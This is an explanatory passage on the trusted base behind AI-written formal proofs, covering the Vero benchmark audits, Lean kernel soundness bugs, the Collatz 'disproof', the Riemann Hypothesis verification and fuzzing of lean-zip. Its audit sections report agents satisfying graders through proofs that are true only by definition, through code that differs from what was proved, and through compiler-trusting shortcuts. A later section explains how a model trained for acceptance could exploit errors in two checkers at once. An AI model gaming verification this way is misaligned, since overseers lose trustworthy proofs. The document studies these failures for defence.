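Most of these rejections don't involve false claims. Typically, the agent had proved a statement about a finite set of cases by running compiled code instead of having Lean's kernel check each case. Lean records this as an extra axiom because the proof then relies on the compiler. In base58, a library that encodes data with 58 characters, GPT-5.5 used this method to show that every character converts to a number and back correctly. The claim is true, but the allowlist rejected 28 of the repository's 53 specifications for relying on the compiler. The other 25 passed, so base58 would presumably have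 counted as solved if the allowlist had included the compiler. Ye, Lou and colleagues classify such rejections as cheating, which seems too harsh for a documented Lean feature. The allowlist only checks whether a proof stays within the premises that the researchers chose to trust.

The third layer looks for new declarations that change what a proof means without adding an axiom. For example, a declaration might redefine "less than or equal to" so that it is true of any two numbers, and every list of numbers would then count as sorted in ascending order. Fixed rules flag suspicious declarations, and a language model decides most of the flagged cases, so this layer can reject harmless declarations and accept harmful ones.

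During development, the researchers found a subtler case in a library for finding shortest paths. The agent's proofs were about a function defined as "whatever answer the specification requires", which made them true by definition. The compiled program ran a separate, ordinary algorithm that none of the proofs covered. That algorithm may well be correct, and its output matched the reference program's on all 20,440 graphs in a test, so the test didn't expose the problem. The grader now rejects any submission that uses the language feature that lets the compiled code differ from the function in the proofs.

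### Defects in the approved specification

All of these audits assume the original specification is correct. To test that assumption while the benchmark was under development, Ye, Lou and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program can meet a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program violates one.

The researchers repaired 38 defective specifications in nine repositories before the final evaluation. Eighteen were mistranslations and 17 lacked a necessary condition. Manual review had missed a contradiction in one repository, where one specification required a decoder to recognise "=" as padding and another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=".

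Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be about 40 (33 × 30 ÷ 25), leaving few undiscovered. But the agents probably overlook some of the same defects, which would make the true total higher.

More importantly, this estimate covers only specifications that an agent can prove wrong. A weak specification is satisfiable, and the reference program meets it, so the agent has nothing to disprove. The contract for Cowbell Packing would have passed this check and every layer of the grader. Ye, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't show a specification is correct or complete, and they rely on manual review for that.

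Vero itself has an example of a missing requirement. One repository solves the assignment problem, matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient but complicated algorithm, and no agent could prove that its answers were optimal. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four agents instead wrote a program that tries every possible matching, and proved all 19 specifications. The program is correct, but for 20 workers and 20 jobs it would have to examine about 2.4 quintillion matchings. The specifications don't limit the running time, so the audits had no basis for rejecting the program.

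A defect in the model of a system can also make a legitimate proof vacuous. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a published TLA+ specification of a Raft-style protocol with the property that no two servers are leaders in the same election term. An agent proved the property without changing the task or adding an assumption. But a mistake in the specification prevents any server from standing for election in a cluster of two or more, so the property holds only because there are never two leaders. The specification also states that a leader is eventually elected. That is false with three or more servers, so trying to prove it could have exposed the mistake.

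## The proof checker, compiler and runtime as assumptions

An audit like Vero's can show that a proof adds no premises of its own, but it relies on Lean's kernel to reject invalid steps. The kernel belongs to the trusted base, the tools and components that must work correctly for a proof to apply to the running program.

### From source code to a running program

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verify cryptographic code written in Rust. Translation tools turn the Rust source into Lean, AI provers write proofs about the Lean version, and the kernel checks them. The Rust compiler then builds the program from the original source, so the program that users run never passes through Lean. A guarantee about that program depends on every component in this table:

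| Step | Trusted component | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the source into logic | Translator | The theorem is about a different program |
| Check the proof | Kernel or SMT solver | A false theorem passes |
| Produce machine code | Compiler | The machine code behaves differently from the source |
| Manage memory and input | Runtime library | A correct program crashes or overwrites its own data |
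| Execute the program | Operating system and hardware | A disk write disappears, or a bit in memory flips |

A translator from Rust to Lean can make a mistake with division. Rust rounds −7 ÷ 2 towards zero and returns −3, while Lean's standard integer division returns −4. If the translator replaced one with the other, the two versions would agree on 7 ÷ 2 but not on −7 ÷ 2. The kernel would then correctly accept a theorem that is true of the Lean version but false of the Rust program. A program written in Lean avoids this risk because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so no translation is needed.

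### Kernels and solvers

A Lean proof can come from a person, a tactic or a language model. In each case, Lean turns it into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument, and the kernel checks that term against the rules of the logic. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

The design makes most errors elsewhere in Lean harmless. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 mention one in `grind`, a tactic that searches for proofs. `grind` could treat two forms of the same bit pattern as different values. In one case this led to a proof that the kernel rejected, so the user lost some time but Lean accepted no false theorem.

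SMT-based verifiers such as Dafny and Verus normally trust both the code that turns a program into proof obligations and the solver's answers. A proof depends on the solver answering "unsatisfiable", which comes with no values to check, whereas anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by substituting the solver's values into the formulas. A solver that misses a solution can therefore cause the verifier to accept a faulty program.

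TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error in cvc5, a widely used solver. A misplaced overflow check could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. TBTL found the error while testing its own verifier. Some solvers can output a proof of "unsatisfiable" that a separate program can check. This reduces the need to trust the solver, but not the need to trust the code that produces the obligations.

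Lean can also accept an invalid proof because of an error outside its kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The error was in a low-level function that extracts a substring. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

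### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Klaus and colleagues write that AI output can't compromise soundness in their pipeline because the kernel checks every proof. That is true only if the kernel is correct, and the kernel was incorrect in July 2026.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 5 gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

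On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it because the kernel omitted a check on one kind of type definition. The same error allowed a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of any statement.

According to Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later. Lean's release notes (2026) also date the corrected version, 4.32.2, to 28 July.

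The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated error. Jeremy Chen had already reported that error, and the current version fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

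This was the second kernel error that Lean's developers fixed within a week. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code can already interfere with the kernel in simpler ways. For proofs from an untrusted source, the developers therefore recommend Lean's *Comparator*. This tool runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, exports the proof as data, and has the kernel check the export. Users can also choose to run a second check with nanoda.

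Comparator protected against Hulin's error but not against the one behind the Collatz disproof, which survived the export. The 10 August release notes list three more soundness errors and a possible fourth. One of them also affected Comparator unless the user added an external checker such as nanoda.

Other proof assistants have had similar problems. A 2026 search found seven such errors in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, mentions past soundness errors in Isabelle.

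### What a second checker adds

The usual argument for a second checker is that two programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument for Lean, which has kernels in several programming languages. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, disagreements between kernels also reveal errors that neither kernel would expose alone.

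The argument for using two proof checkers is strongest for accidental faults. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000 and the checkers err independently, both will accept about one faulty proof in a million.

A generator that looks for errors in the checkers can defeat both by finding one usable error in each and writing a proof that exploits them together. The two errors don't have to be the same. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing an error that the generator can find and use this way. If these chances are independent, the generator has a 1% chance of being able to defeat both checkers, which is 10,000 times the earlier figure. These numbers are invented to show why agreement between checkers is weaker evidence when the proof comes from a system that can search for errors. Training that rewards a model for acceptance also rewards exploiting such errors,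 just as it rewards adding unproved assumptions.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz disproof needed two distinct errors. He adds that users need current versions of both checkers. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, and the disagreement would have exposed the error in Lean's kernel.

Some checkers are less independent than they look because they reuse another checker's code. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker. Its developer, Carneiro, has since proved parts of it correct, and this work exposed a soundness error. But lean4lean shared the July error because its handling of these type definitions was ported from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes a modified copy of nanoda, which could inherit nanoda's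 errors in the same way.

The Lean Kernel Arena runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. Nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. This is good evidence that these three no longer have the known errors, but the set can't include errors nobody has found.

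### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians had to rely on these checkers for a far more important result in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read.

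A day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) report its state on 22 November:

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem really the Riemann Hypothesis? | Two tools compare the five main theorems with their intended statements | Match |
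| Does the proof assume its conclusion? | List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Is every step valid? | Nanoda and another checker, con-leche, read the full export | Accepted |
| | The official kernel and lean4lean check each file separately | Accepted |
| | The official kernel reads the full export | Still running |
| Does the export match the published code? | Rebuild it on an isolated machine with no network | All 61.5 billion bytes identical |

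A proof checker's kernel can't determine whether a formal statement matches the intended mathematical one. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which helped because Alpöge didn't have to supply his own. Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which can reveal a faulty definition.

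Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities' joint statement and describes two further safeguards. First, the checkers worked from an export that contains only data. Lean source files can run code while Lean compiles them, so using the export prevented malicious code in the library from interfering with the checks. Second, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

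A proof about a checker protects better against a deliberate search for errors than one more unverified checker does, because the proof covers errors that nobody has found yet. But a soundness proof for the whole of Lean's logic has to assume something that the logic can't establish, because a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime when it runs, because it is written in Lean.

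The evidence is still much stronger than it was for the Collatz disproof, which had passed the official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have to exploit an error in the official kernel, a separate error in nanoda, and a failure in con-leche despite its soundness proof. Hardware faults are an unlikely explanation because, according to unwire.hk, dozens of people compiled the library successfully.

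The checks don't show why the hypothesis is true. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet. An explanation that mathematicians can follow would also provide a check that doesn't depend on any of these programs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft of such an explanation.

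### What testing found in lean-zip

Unlike a mathematical proof, a verified program has to run as well as pass the checker. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built the lean-zip compression library with Claude Code between February and April 2026. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took about 660 Claude sessions. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 GiB returns exactly the original data.

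That theorem alone doesn't require the library to compress anything, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't show whether lean-zip can read files that other programs have compressed.

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would tell Claude that the code was verified, and then had a Claude agent test it over a weekend. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. After about 105.8 million runs, it had found two defects:

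- The archive parser, which reads the structure of a ZIP file, trusted the size that the file gave for its contents. A tiny file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The parser had no theorems at all.
- The Lean runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve for an extremely large array. The sum overflowed to a small number, so the program could write past the end of the reserved memory. The error affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

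The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Fuzzing can't show that none exist, and this test targeted crashes and memory errors more than wrong output. Still, the result fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems, where the bugs were in the code and tools around the verified protocols.

To rule out the parser defect, someone has to write a specification that covers malformed files and prove that the parser meets it. No theorem about lean-zip's source code could have exposed the defect in the runtime, which is C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

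### What verified compilers add

A compiler can also introduce errors into a program that was correct in its source language. A verified compiler comes with a proof that every behaviour of the machine code is one that the source program allows. Write B(source) and B(machine) for the sets of possible behaviours, and S for those that the specification permits:

1. The proof about the program establishes that B(source) is contained in S.
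2. The proof about the compiler establishes that B(machine) is contained in B(source).
3. B(machine) is therefore contained in S, so the machine code meets the specification as well.

CompCert, a C compiler with proofs in Rocq, is the best-known verified compiler. Its guarantee applies only to programs without undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. A tool like Frama-C can prove that a C program meets this condition.

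The post about lean-zip cites the 2011 CSmith study, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. seL4's developers instead proved that the compiled kernel matches its C source. This removes the need to trust the compiler for that program, but the tools that make the comparison must still be trusted.

A verified compiler for Lean would not have prevented the memory error that lean-zip exposed, because the faulty function is part of the hand-written runtime. A proof that a compiler preserves behaviour usually covers a program's results but not its timing, so a verified compiler could still introduce the kind of timing leak that Philipp's agents had to test for. The proof also relies on a mathematical model of the processor's instructions, which a physical chip can depart from.
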